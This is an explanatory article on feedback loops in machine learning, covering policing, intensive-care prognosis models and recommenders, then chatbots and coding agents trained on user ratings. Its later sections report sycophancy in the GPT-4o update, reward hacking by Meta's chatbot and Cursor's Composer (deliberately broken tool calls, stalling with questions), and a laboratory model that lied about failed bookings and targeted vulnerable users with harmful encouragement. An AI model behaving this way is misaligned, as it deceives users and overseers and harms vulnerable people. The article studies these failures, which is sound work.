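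A model that uses reported crime can still direct patrols unevenly across neighbourhoods. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) cites a 2021 investigation which found that PredPol's predictions disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods and largely avoided white ones. This need not contradict the Los Angeles result, which concerns arrests rather than predictions.

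### False alarms in intensive care

While a model used in policing affects whether anyone records an event, a model used in medicine can affect whether the event happens. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that a patient in intensive care will die. The doctors trust it and give painkillers and comfort instead of treatment, and the patient dies. The hospital records a death, so the wrong prediction appears correct in the data for the next version. If the model instead wrongly predicts survival, the doctors treat the patient, who dies anyway, and the record shows that the model was wrong.

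Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated this in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, using the records of about 31,000 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital, about 10% of which ended in death. Whenever the model predicted death for a patient who had survived, the simulation changed the record to a death with a probability equal to the clinicians' trust in the model. The model then trained on the changed records. Adam and colleagues tested each version of the model on patients whose records they had left unchanged, which a real hospital could not do.

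The main measure was the false-positive rate, the share of surviving patients for whom the model predicts death. With complete trust in the model, this rate kept rising with the number of updates, but it rose more slowly when the model started with more clean data. In one series of tests, the rate for a model first trained on 100 patients went from 20% to 45.6% after 30 new patients. For a model first trained on 1,000 patients, it stayed at about 19% after 20. A hospital with a large archive from before the model's release therefore has some protection, as long as it keeps using the archive.

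The usual performance measure, the AUC (area under the curve), may not show this at all. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose three survivors have scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, two patients who died have 0.6 and 0.8, and the model predicts death above 0.5. All five predictions are correct. If an update adds 0.2 to every score, the survivor who had 0.4 now has 0.6, and the model wrongly predicts death. The false-positive rate has risen from zero to a third, but the AUC is still 1 because the order hasn't changed. Much the same happened with a simple linear model in the simulation, where the AUC stayed flat while false positives climbed.

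Choosing a new threshold after each update did not solve the problem. Adam and colleagues set each threshold so that the model would flag 20% of the survivors in all the data collected so far. But some survivors were mislabeled as deaths in those data, so flagging them did not count as an error. On clean test data, the model flagged more than 20% of survivors.

The update method made a large difference to the rise in false positives. Updating on the latest batch alone raised them most, refitting on the past year's data was nearly as bad, and refitting on all the data, including the original training set, raised them least. This reverses earlier advice for the same hospital, where refitting on the past year's data had worked best after the record system changed in 2008. That change was unrelated to any model, and it made the older data out of date. In a feedback loop, the older data are useful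 because they are the only data the model has not influenced.

Sometimes not updating the model at all worked better. Adam and colleagues compared random forests, which combine many decision trees, over two decades of data. Without feedback, a model they retrained every year clearly beat one they trained only once, on data from 1996 and 1997, but with feedback the model trained once did better.

False positives rose much more slowly when sceptical clinicians followed the model only part of the time, and the clinicians' own error rate mattered much less than the model's. Adam and colleagues also tried a more realistic rule, in which trust fell as the model's false-positive rate rose. This worked for one kind of model but not for the random forest, whose threshold had moved up so far that its false-positive rate on the original training data looked better, so trust increased.

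The most effective remedy that Adam and colleagues tested was a crude one, leaving every patient the model had flagged out of the new training data. The results came close to those of an ideal method in which the false records were known. Removing only the flagged cases about which the model was least confident did worse than randomly removing a similar number of patients recorded as deaths. Adam and colleagues warn that the success of leaving out all flagged patients may not carry over to other hospitals, because doing so improved the AUC on these data even without a feedback loop.

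The paper describes its simulation as a worst case. It assumes that every surviving patient would have died if the clinicians had believed a prediction of death. In practice, many patients recover with little treatment and doctors have other information, so the direction of the error is more certain than its size.

### Accurate predictions that harm patients

Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues describe an invented case in which an ordinary treatment rule creates such a loop (*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, 2025). The case involves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. ECMO is scarce and risky, so a hospital reserves it for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. From 2020 to 2025, the hospital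 does not offer them ECMO, and they die. The team then retrains the model, which now predicts 0%. If ECMO had improved during those years, nobody would find out, because no such patient received it.

An error of one percentage point, the difference between 9% and 10%, would normally be a very good result, but here the threshold means that no patients are treated. This is the same problem as in the market trader and bank examples, except that here the outcome also gets worse.

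By contrast, a successful model can appear inaccurate. If a model warns of septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure during an infection, and doctors prevent it, the warning counts as a false alarm. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that the models whose warnings lead to the most effective treatments may look the least accurate. A hospital could therefore drop a model that was saving lives, or retrain it until it stopped giving warnings.

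van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, proved that a higher AUC after release can mean that patients are worse off. Their example is radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A hospital that used to treat everyone decides to spare patients the side effects if they are unlikely to live for six months. Its model correctly predicts shorter survival for fast-growing tumours, so those patients no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones.

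Suppose, for example, that half of the patients have slow-growing tumours, and that 70% of this group survive six months both before and after the change. Among patients with fast-growing tumours, six-month survival is 50% with radiotherapy and 30% without it. Overall survival then falls from 60% to 50%. The survival gap between the groups widens from 20 points to 40, so the model separates survivors from non-survivors better, and its AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70.

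A fall in AUC is no more reliable as a sign of harm. van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out what a change means when the model adds one yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow growth, to a rule that previously treated everyone or no one:

| Who gets treatment under the model | Before the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone treated | Harm | Benefit |
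| Patients with a good outlook | No one treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one treated | Harm | Benefit |

The table assumes that the mix of patients stays the same and that the hospital used to treat everyone or no one, though real hospitals rarely did either. Still, a hospital that sees its AUC go up by 0.1 has to know its old treatment policy before it can tell whether patients are better off. Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a model is useful either. A model is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the patients to whom it gives a 30% risk have the outcome. van Amsterdam and colleagues showed that in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after it starts to guide treatment has not changed any outcomes, so it is useless for guiding treatment.

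*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that an earlier prediction influenced, and looking for patients whose doctors treated them despite a poor prediction or had no access to the model. Such patients are like the market traders who got a loan anyway, although doctors probably had reasons for treating them that also affected their chances. *The PALLI-AI Framework* (2026), a checklist for AI tools in end-of-life care, lists self-fulfilling prophecies as a hazard and notes that generic guidance largely omits them.

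Clinicians' decisions can also enter the model as inputs. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) analyses a model that learns to copy the clinician's actions instead of assessing the patient. In its mathematical example, the model did worse than a constant guess of 50% for the group whose clinicians' actions were a less reliable guide to illness. If a hospital then showed the model's predictions to the same clinicians, their actions would partly reflect those predictions, and the next version of the model would learn partly from the previous version's output.

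The cases in these papers are hypothetical or mathematical, so they show that harm can go unnoticed, but they don't show how often this happens. The most direct way to find out is a trial in which some hospital units use the model and others do not. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend such trials but note that they are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. Another option is a model that predicts each patient's outcome with and without the treatment. This would have revealed the radiotherapy mistake, but it needs data from randomised trials or strong assumptions about why doctors treated some patients and not others.

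### Recommenders

A recommender chooses which films, songs or products a user sees, and learns from what the user picks. The data it learns from therefore reflects both users' tastes and the recommender's earlier choices. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) call this algorithmic confounding in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*.

They simulated 100 users with fixed tastes, who were more likely to choose items near the top of their lists. Ten new items arrived every round. For each recommender, they measured how much each user's choices overlapped with those of the most similar user. Since people with similar tastes naturally choose some of the same things, they compared this overlap with the overlap under an ideal recommender based on everyone's true tastes.

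When Chaney and colleagues trained the recommenders only once, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. When they retrained after every round, the overlap kept growing without a matching gain in users' enjoyment of their choices. This happened with every method they tried except random recommendations and the ideal recommender. The users who got the least enjoyment tended to have the most overlap with their nearest neighbour, which suggests that the system was pushing people with unusual tastes towards choices that suited someone else. Fybish and Susnjak describe a more general form of this tendency, in which models trained on the results of earlier models rely more and more on the majority.

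Testing a new recommender on old logs does not reveal the problem. The logs contain what users chose from the old system's lists, so a new system that makes similar recommendations gets a better score. A system that serves people with unusual tastes better could fail the test, because those people were never shown the items it recommends.

Chaney and colleagues assumed that tastes do not change, but Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, simulated a user whose tastes did. The user usually became more interested in an item after clicking on it and less interested after ignoring it. The recommender showed five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. Unless the recommender chose at random, both its recommendations and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to five items.

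More accurate recommenders narrowed users' interests faster. The recommender that narrowed them fastest picked the items the user would react to most strongly, and it also got the most clicks in the long run. For a recommender that knew the user's interests exactly, a small amount of randomness made the narrowing worse, because it sometimes found an item the user reacted to even more strongly. Larger amounts slowed the narrowing. The best remedy was to explore continually and keep adding new items, so that the system did not have to show the same ones indefinitely. This remedy still failed for recommenders that knew the user too well and had no reason to explore.

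The narrowing follows almost directly from the assumption that every viewing raises or lowers a user's interest and nothing counteracts the change. In the simulation, even random recommendations eventually drive interest to extremes. The simulation is therefore better evidence about which designs speed up the narrowing than about whether it happens to real users.

Field studies from the same period had mixed results. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2014 study of MovieLens, a film-rating website, which found that both the recommended films and the films people watched became less varied over time. That fits both simulations. On Facebook, a 2015 study found that people's own choices contributed more to echo chambers than the algorithm did. A 2016 study linked online services to greater political polarisation, but also to more exposure to opposing opinions, and several studies of online news found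 no sign of narrowing. Together, these studies support the claim that a recommender can speed up or slow down a change that also depends on the user, but not the claim that repeated updates will confine every user to an ever smaller set of items.

### Signs in the data and the effect of retraining

Each of these loops shows up differently, and in several cases it looks like an improvement. Adam and colleagues suggest checking, after release, whether the model predicted a larger share of recorded deaths than before. If the share has risen and nothing else about the model or the patients has changed, predictions may be causing some of the deaths, even though a team would normally welcome the increase.

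| Loop | What the data show | What retraining on recent records does |
|---|---|---|
| Refused loans | Predictions match repayments among accepted applicants, but some groups have no recent outcomes | Corrects estimates that are too optimistic and keeps those that are too pessimistic |
| Patrols | Discovered crime follows patrol hours and departs from surveys of victims or residents | Preserves an arbitrary split, or widens it |
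| Self-fulfilling prognosis | Outcomes worsen among patients who lost treatment, while the AUC may hold or rise | Makes the prediction more extreme |
| Successful warnings | Fewer bad outcomes than predicted, mostly where staff acted on the warning | Lowers the risk scores, so treatment may stop and the bad outcomes return |
| Recommendations | Users' choices overlap more, and clicks concentrate on fewer items | Increases the overlap |

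Retraining does the most damage in the third row, because each new version makes the outcome worse and the next is trained on the result. The fourth row is the cycle from the opening hospital example, in which extra care and high risk scores alternated. For patrols and recommendations, the effect of retraining depends more on the details. If patrols are proportional to recorded crime and the gap in crime rates is small, many updates may change little, but a rule that always picks the top of the list can do its damage in a single update.

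To tell these cases apart, a team needs to know what the model recommended each time and whether anyone followed the recommendation, but many logs contain only the outcome. Chaney and colleagues advise recording which recommender was in use alongside each user's behaviour, and Balcarcel and colleagues want hospitals to measure how often clinicians follow a model's advice. A hospital whose model predicted more septic shock than occurred can then check whether the patients who didn't develop it as predicted were those whose doctors acted on the warning.

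## When users' ratings and reactions train the next version

Chatbots and coding agents can learn from their users much as recommenders learn from clicks. A user taps a thumb or a heart under an answer, or keeps the code an agent wrote, and the company uses that reaction to train the next version. The loop is direct because the model wrote what people reacted to. Unlike a film recommender, which can only choose among existing films, a language model can write whatever gets the reaction.

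### How a thumbs-up becomes a reward

Developers first train a language model on a very large amount of text, and then on example answers that it should imitate, a step called supervised fine-tuning. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, software scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The score, called the reward signal, usually combines several marks, such as those for correctness, helpfulness and safety, each with its own weight.

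Training needs a score for answers that no user has seen, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict users' ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this process for Meta's assistant, Meta AI, whose users can press on a reply and leave a heart. The researchers collected a million examples of replies with and without hearts, and trained a small language model to estimate the probability that a reply would get one. Only about 0.1% of replies get a heart, so they raised the share to 10% in the training data.

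After that, the chatbot is trained on the reward model's scores instead of directly on people's reactions. Any feature of a reply that tends to occur with a heart reaction raises the score, whether or not it is why people gave the heart.

### Who rates, and when

Most users never rate anything. According to Han and colleagues, hearts cluster in companionship, recommendations and personal writing. Someone who asks when a tax form is due, reads the date and leaves probably got a good answer, but it is recorded as a reply without a heart, the same as a bad one. The bank in the previous section had no repayment records for the applicants it refused, whereas here the users decide which cases get a label, and the reward model treats a missing heart as a mildly negative rating.

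Timing distorts the ratings too. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) examines thumbs-up reactions from a Meta service on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger where people chat with invented characters. Users often skipped the rating when the model asked a clarifying question and rated the final answer instead, so a reward model trained on those ratings scored long answers higher than clarifying questions. Many thumbs-up came at the end of a conversation, when people and chatbots thank each other and say good night. The ratio of positive to negative ratings also differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the reward model could predict a rating from the type of use alone.

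A more basic problem is that people rate an answer before they know what comes of it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. In some, Claude confirmed that someone was being persecuted or wrote a user's romantic messages word for word. Even the most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Some people who sent messages Claude had drafted later regretted it and said the words were not theirs.

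Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm because they could rarely see what users did next. They also acknowledge that some people may want to hand over a decision. Still, a company that trained on those thumbs-up ratings would be rewarding the conversations it had most reason to check.

### When the flattering answer wins

Suppose a user shows a chatbot a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on quality and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and quality has the rest, the total rewards are

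candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The two are equal when w is one third, and above that the flattering answer wins.

| Weight on approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

In general, the flattering answer scores higher once approval's weight exceeds the quality gap divided by the sum of the quality gap and the approval gap, here 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or about 33%. If the flattering answer were only 0.05 worse in quality, that threshold would fall to about 11%. As the weight grows, flattery therefore appears first where it lowers quality only slightly, in remarks that few testers would object to, and later in the answer about the bad business plan.

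A model can cross the tipping point without anyone making a large change. Suppose quality has a weight of 1 and approval a weight of 0.3, so approval's share of the total is 23%. One engineer raises approval's weight to 0.45, which alone would bring its share to 31%. Another lowers quality's weight to 0.7, which alone would bring approval's share to 30%. Both changes pass when the team tests them separately. Together they raise approval's share to 39%, and the flattering answer gets the highest score.

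The reward determines which way the model moves, and the strength of training determines how far. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the theory. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and sycophancy means telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Training normally includes a penalty for straying from the starting model, and in the ideal case it changes the probability of each answer by a simple rule:

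new probability ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

Here r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training. Suppose that the starting model flatters the user 20% of the time and that approval has a weight of 0.4, so the flattering answer's reward is 0.04 higher. Training with β = 10 raises flattery to 27%, and β = 50 raises it to 65%. Five updates at β = 10, each starting from the previous version, also end at 65%, although no single update adds more than 10 percentage points. A team that compares each version only with the previous one might accept all five updates.

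Shapira and colleagues also measured how often publicly available reward models score agreement with the user above correction. They took factual questions, added a false belief on the user's part, and generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-reward answer from a larger set of candidates led to more sycophantic answers on those prompts but more truthful ones on the rest, so an average over all prompts could easily hide the increase in sycophancy.

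They suspect that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, since someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer an answer that shares it. They did not test this, but in consumer products the person who gives a thumbs-up is nearly always the one who wrote the prompt. They propose subtracting a penalty from an answer's score when it agrees with a user's false belief, just large enough to keep such agreement at the starting model's rate. For the business plan, the penalty would be 0.04. This is difficult because software has to detect both that the user is wrong and that the answer agrees, and the model may learn during training to exploit the software's mistakes.

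### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When a user jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot said the idea had potential, according to the *New York Times* investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

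The update combined changes to the use of feedback, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations and the freshness of its data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but in OpenAI's early assessment, together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some conversations, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

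The tests before the release gave little warning. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version while others kept the old one. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. According to the *Times* report, the company had narrowed many candidates to a handful before this test. Users preferred the standout, known internally as HH, and it made them more likely to come back daily.

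Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and to keep the conversation going, and employees set up a chat channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Managers had to weigh these impressions against good metrics, and they released the update.

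OpenAI's account, together with posts by its chief executive, Sam Altman, that Fortune reported, gives the following timeline.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | The release begins |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| 26–27 April | OpenAI watches early use and feedback |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | OpenAI changes the system prompt to limit the damage |
| Monday 28 April | The rollback to an earlier version begins and takes about 24 hours |
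| Tuesday 29 April | Altman announces that all free users have the earlier version again, with paid users to follow |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its detailed account |

OpenAI's two explanations differ in emphasis. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback, while the second attributes it to several changes. The *Times* reports that the teams who examined HH found that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. These explanations are compatible, but neither of OpenAI's accounts includes how much weight each signal had, or results for a version trained without the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from that signal.

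The A/B test was weak evidence, largely regardless of its size, because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and had just trained the model on the same kind of feedback. Good ratings showed that the training had worked, but not whether it had been a good idea. A short test also misses effects that build up slowly. The testers' unease was the only evidence that did not come from users' approval.

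The rollback restored a version from late March, known as GG, which was not neutral either. Altman wrote that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. They also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The April version cannot explain most of what they describe, because it was live for only a few days and the first worrying emails had reached Altman in March.

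OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and later tightened its launch rules, but it kept using users' approval. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) stated that the aim was not to hold people's attention, and that the company also looked at whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly. That month OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less, and some users complained that it was cold. By October, the *Times* reports, an internal memo had set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December, Altman asked staff for "better use of user signals", according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*.

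The *Journal*'s report *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* attributes GPT-4o's popularity to training on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day. Early versions that relied heavily on these signals did not improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning, but users became attached to GPT-4o. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI announced it would retire the model on 13 February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it every day, and many of them protested.

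### Hearts, farewells and emojis at Meta

Han and colleagues published what happens as the weight on approval goes up, which OpenAI did not. They trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts, with the weights for helpfulness and safety fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. They then randomly assigned Meta AI users to the versions, and each version received at least a million prompts.

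| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The farewells are an example of reward hacking, which means raising the reward in a way the designers did not want. People often leave a heart as they leave a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. The reward model learned to associate farewells with hearts, which trained the chatbot to say goodbye. In some conversations, the version with the highest weight said goodbye at every turn, even to users who had typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

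The percentages make the gain look larger than it was. A 28% increase on a base of 0.1% is 280 more hearts per million replies, while about 20,800 more replies per million contained a farewell.

Han and colleagues had good reasons for choosing hearts. Users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week, and across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts. But the researchers had not trained any of those versions to get hearts. An excellent measure can become a poor one when a model is trained to increase it. If the chatbot writes an unprompted "Sending love!", for example, a user may reply with a heart without being any more likely to return the next week.

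Nie and colleagues were more cautious with the character chatbots. They built 15 versions, the first seven before the public launch in July 2024. Trained annotators supplied the main reward by choosing the more engaging of two replies. The researchers considered thumbs-up models unsuitable as a direct reward, for the reasons given above, and used them only to help rank candidate replies. The best replies then became examples for supervised fine-tuning. In week-long A/B tests, seven of the eight versions after the launch increased engagement, with active users engaging up to 19.4% more.

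The exception was version 12. Its reward model scored the new replies above the old ones in 70.7% of comparisons on users' conversations, an unusually high share, but in only 43.7% on internal conversations. Active users engaged 2.9% less, and emojis had become conspicuously frequent. Keeping users' ratings out of the main reward would not have prevented this, because that reward came from annotators. Nie and colleagues now aim for about 60% in such comparisons and treat anything above 65% as a warning and a reason to hold a version back.

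They also found a loop that bypasses the reward. In one experiment they removed all emojis from replies before scoring them, so emojis could not affect the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The training prompts were real conversations that contained the chatbot's earlier replies, and the model copied their style. To fix this, a team would have to clean the old conversations as well as correct the reward model.

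The conversations have to be recent, however, because reward models quickly become less accurate. One that Nie and colleagues trained on data up to September 2024 picked the annotators' preferred reply in 60.8% of live-chat comparisons from its own period, but in only 50.3% of those from October, no better than chance. Prompts from the latest version's conversations also led to 10.6% more engagement among active users than prompts from older versions. This is a strong practical reason to keep the loop running. Meta wanted engagement, but these figures don't measure whether people were better off for chatting more.

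### A coding agent with a new version every five hours

Users have a firmer basis for reacting to code than to advice, because they can run code. Cursor, which makes a code editor, uses their reactions to train its coding agent, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. The editor records what users do with the agent's work, and software turns this into rewards. Cursor then updates all of the model's weights, tests the new checkpoint and releases it if nothing has become much worse. The cycle takes about five hours.

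The speed matters because data from the version being trained carry less risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%.

Composer also found two ways to avoid bad rewards. To read a file or run a command, the agent has to write a tool call in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the call was invalid. Suppose that the agent has a 30% chance of completing a task, and that success earns +1 and failure −1. Trying is then worth

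0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4

on average, while a deliberately broken call is worth 0, because Cursor throws the example away. With these rewards, breaking the call pays whenever the chance of success is below 50%. Composer learned to do this on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor solved the problem by counting broken calls as failures, so that in this example they would earn −1 and trying would again be the better choice.

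The second hack was harder to correct. Part of the reward depended on the agent's edits, and code that Composer had not written could not count against it, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor could not simply penalise questions, because asking is often the right thing to do. But the reward never made asking another question worse than editing, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate.

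Jackson and colleagues concede that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk, but argue that it also makes hacks "harder for the model to get away with". A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and object when the model cheats, which alerts developers to the problem.

Neither of their examples quite supports this. Users who got a broken tool call may well have been annoyed, but Cursor's own software discarded the record before their annoyance could affect training. In the second case, a chart of editing rates revealed the problem, and Jackson and colleagues mention no complaints. Such monitoring also works in simulations. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor's researchers, while training the model in simulated coding sessions, noticed that it had begun to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments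 or to use only the terminal. They added rewards to discourage such habits.

Jackson and colleagues also state that the argument holds only if the reward captures what users want. Even a sensible measure, such as the share of edits that users keep, can fail to do this. Suppose an agent gets 100 requests, 80 easy and 20 risky, and users keep 90% of its easy edits and 40% of its risky ones. If the agent attempts every edit, users keep 80 of 100. If it instead answers every risky request with a question and never makes the edit, they keep 72 of 80. The share kept rises from 80% to 90%, but users get eight fewer useful edits. Cursor's A/B figures do not include an editing rate, so they cannot rule out a small effect of this kind.

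Users make a hack harder to get away with when they notice it quickly and the company keeps its traces. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour. If a subtle bug comes to light after three weeks, the original edit will already have counted as a success, and up to a hundred newer checkpoints may have followed the one that wrote it.

### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when users cannot notice a failure or do not want to. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model by later standards, and simulated the users with other language models. In each round, the simulated users rated their conversations, and the researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated ones. The four settings were a therapy chat, a booking service, advice on risky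 actions and political questions.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the model had started with ordinary safety training. In the booking service, the booking software returned an error that users could not see. Users gave bad ratings when the model reported the error, so it learned to tell them the booking had gone through. In the therapy chat, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted such encouragement.

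Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that they would give harmful encouragement a good rating. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while it continued to give everyone else proper advice. This would be very hard to detect from average approval. If the gameable 2% went from approving 30% of answers to approving 90%, overall approval would rise by 1.2 percentage points, which the team would see as a modest improvement.

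The safeguards tested helped in some settings and backfired in others. Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when it made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on public safety tests. Another safeguard used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking service, the model then stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training. When 2% of users were gameable, the scores were the same as the original model's.

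Williams and colleagues simulated all the users in these experiments and chose settings in which they expected problems. They admit that some of the simulated users were implausible. They cite a study from the same period in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions.

The evidence since then supports the milder part of their results. The GPT-4o update and Meta's experiment with hearts showed that real users' approval can push a model towards flattery and empty friendliness. Shapira and colleagues found the same tendency in ordinary reward models, and Sharma and colleagues found that real users approved of conversations that put them at risk. Composer's broken tool calls resemble the false booking confirmations because both exploited something the feedback did not capture. None of these cases shows a commercial model learning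 from live ratings to pick out vulnerable people and treat them worse. That behaviour has been shown only in the laboratory, although the ratings and averages that companies publish would not reveal it.

### What to do with the ratings

Companies have good reasons to learn from their users. Han and colleagues argue that paid annotators who follow a rulebook do not represent the people who use a product, and Cursor's engineers find it much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Keeping users out would not remove the bias toward agreement, because annotators can also prefer to hear that they are right.

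The case for keeping ratings out of the reward is strongest where users cannot check the answer when they rate it. A programmer who deletes the agent's code has tested it at least a little, but someone who gives a thumbs-up to praise for a business plan, or to a diagnosis of a partner's character, has not tested the answer at all. For such advice, the accounts from OpenAI and Meta suggest leaving approval out of the direct reward, or giving it a small weight and measuring what gets worse as a result, as Han and colleagues did. For code, a reward based on what users keep is easier to defend, provided the team also counts how often the agent avoids the task.

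User approval still shapes a model if it is removed from the reward but decides which version gets released. Shapira and colleagues proved that choosing the highest-scoring of several answers amplifies whatever the score favours, much as training does, and that the effect can be stronger when there are more answers to choose from. The same should hold for choosing between versions of a model, so a company that tests ten candidates and releases the one with the most thumbs-up is in effect slowly training on thumbs-up. OpenAI picked HH from a handful of candidates partly because users liked it best, so approval affected the outcome twice.

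Ratings are safer for choosing which conversations to review than for training the model directly. The shop that sells coffee machines could have its staff check every chat with a thumbs-down against the manual, along with random samples of chats with a thumbs-up and chats with no rating. The random samples matter most, because a customer told that the grinder has a two-year warranty will probably be pleased with the answer even if it is wrong. Checking 200 chats at five minutes each would take about 17 hours before each quarterly update. The staff's corrected answers could then go into the training data in place of the ratings.

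## When a model's own text enters its training data

A language model's text can reach the training data of later models by two routes. In the first, people post a model's answers on websites and forums, and a company later collects those pages as training text, usually without knowing which of them a model wrote. In the second, a laboratory deliberately reuses its own models' answers, either as examples for supervised fine-tuning or as preference data (pairs of answers with the better one labeled). The second route is shorter and much easier to inspect, and OpenAI inspected it in 2026 because its models kept mentioning goblins.

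### OpenAI's goblins

In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI investigated its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to check for those words too. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared in metaphors, where a single "little goblin" was harmless, and the increases did not seem alarming at the time.

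The rise was larger with GPT-5.4 a few months later. A second analysis traced most uses of "goblin" to "Nerdy", a personality that users could choose in ChatGPT, which added a system prompt asking for playful language. Nerdy answers made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

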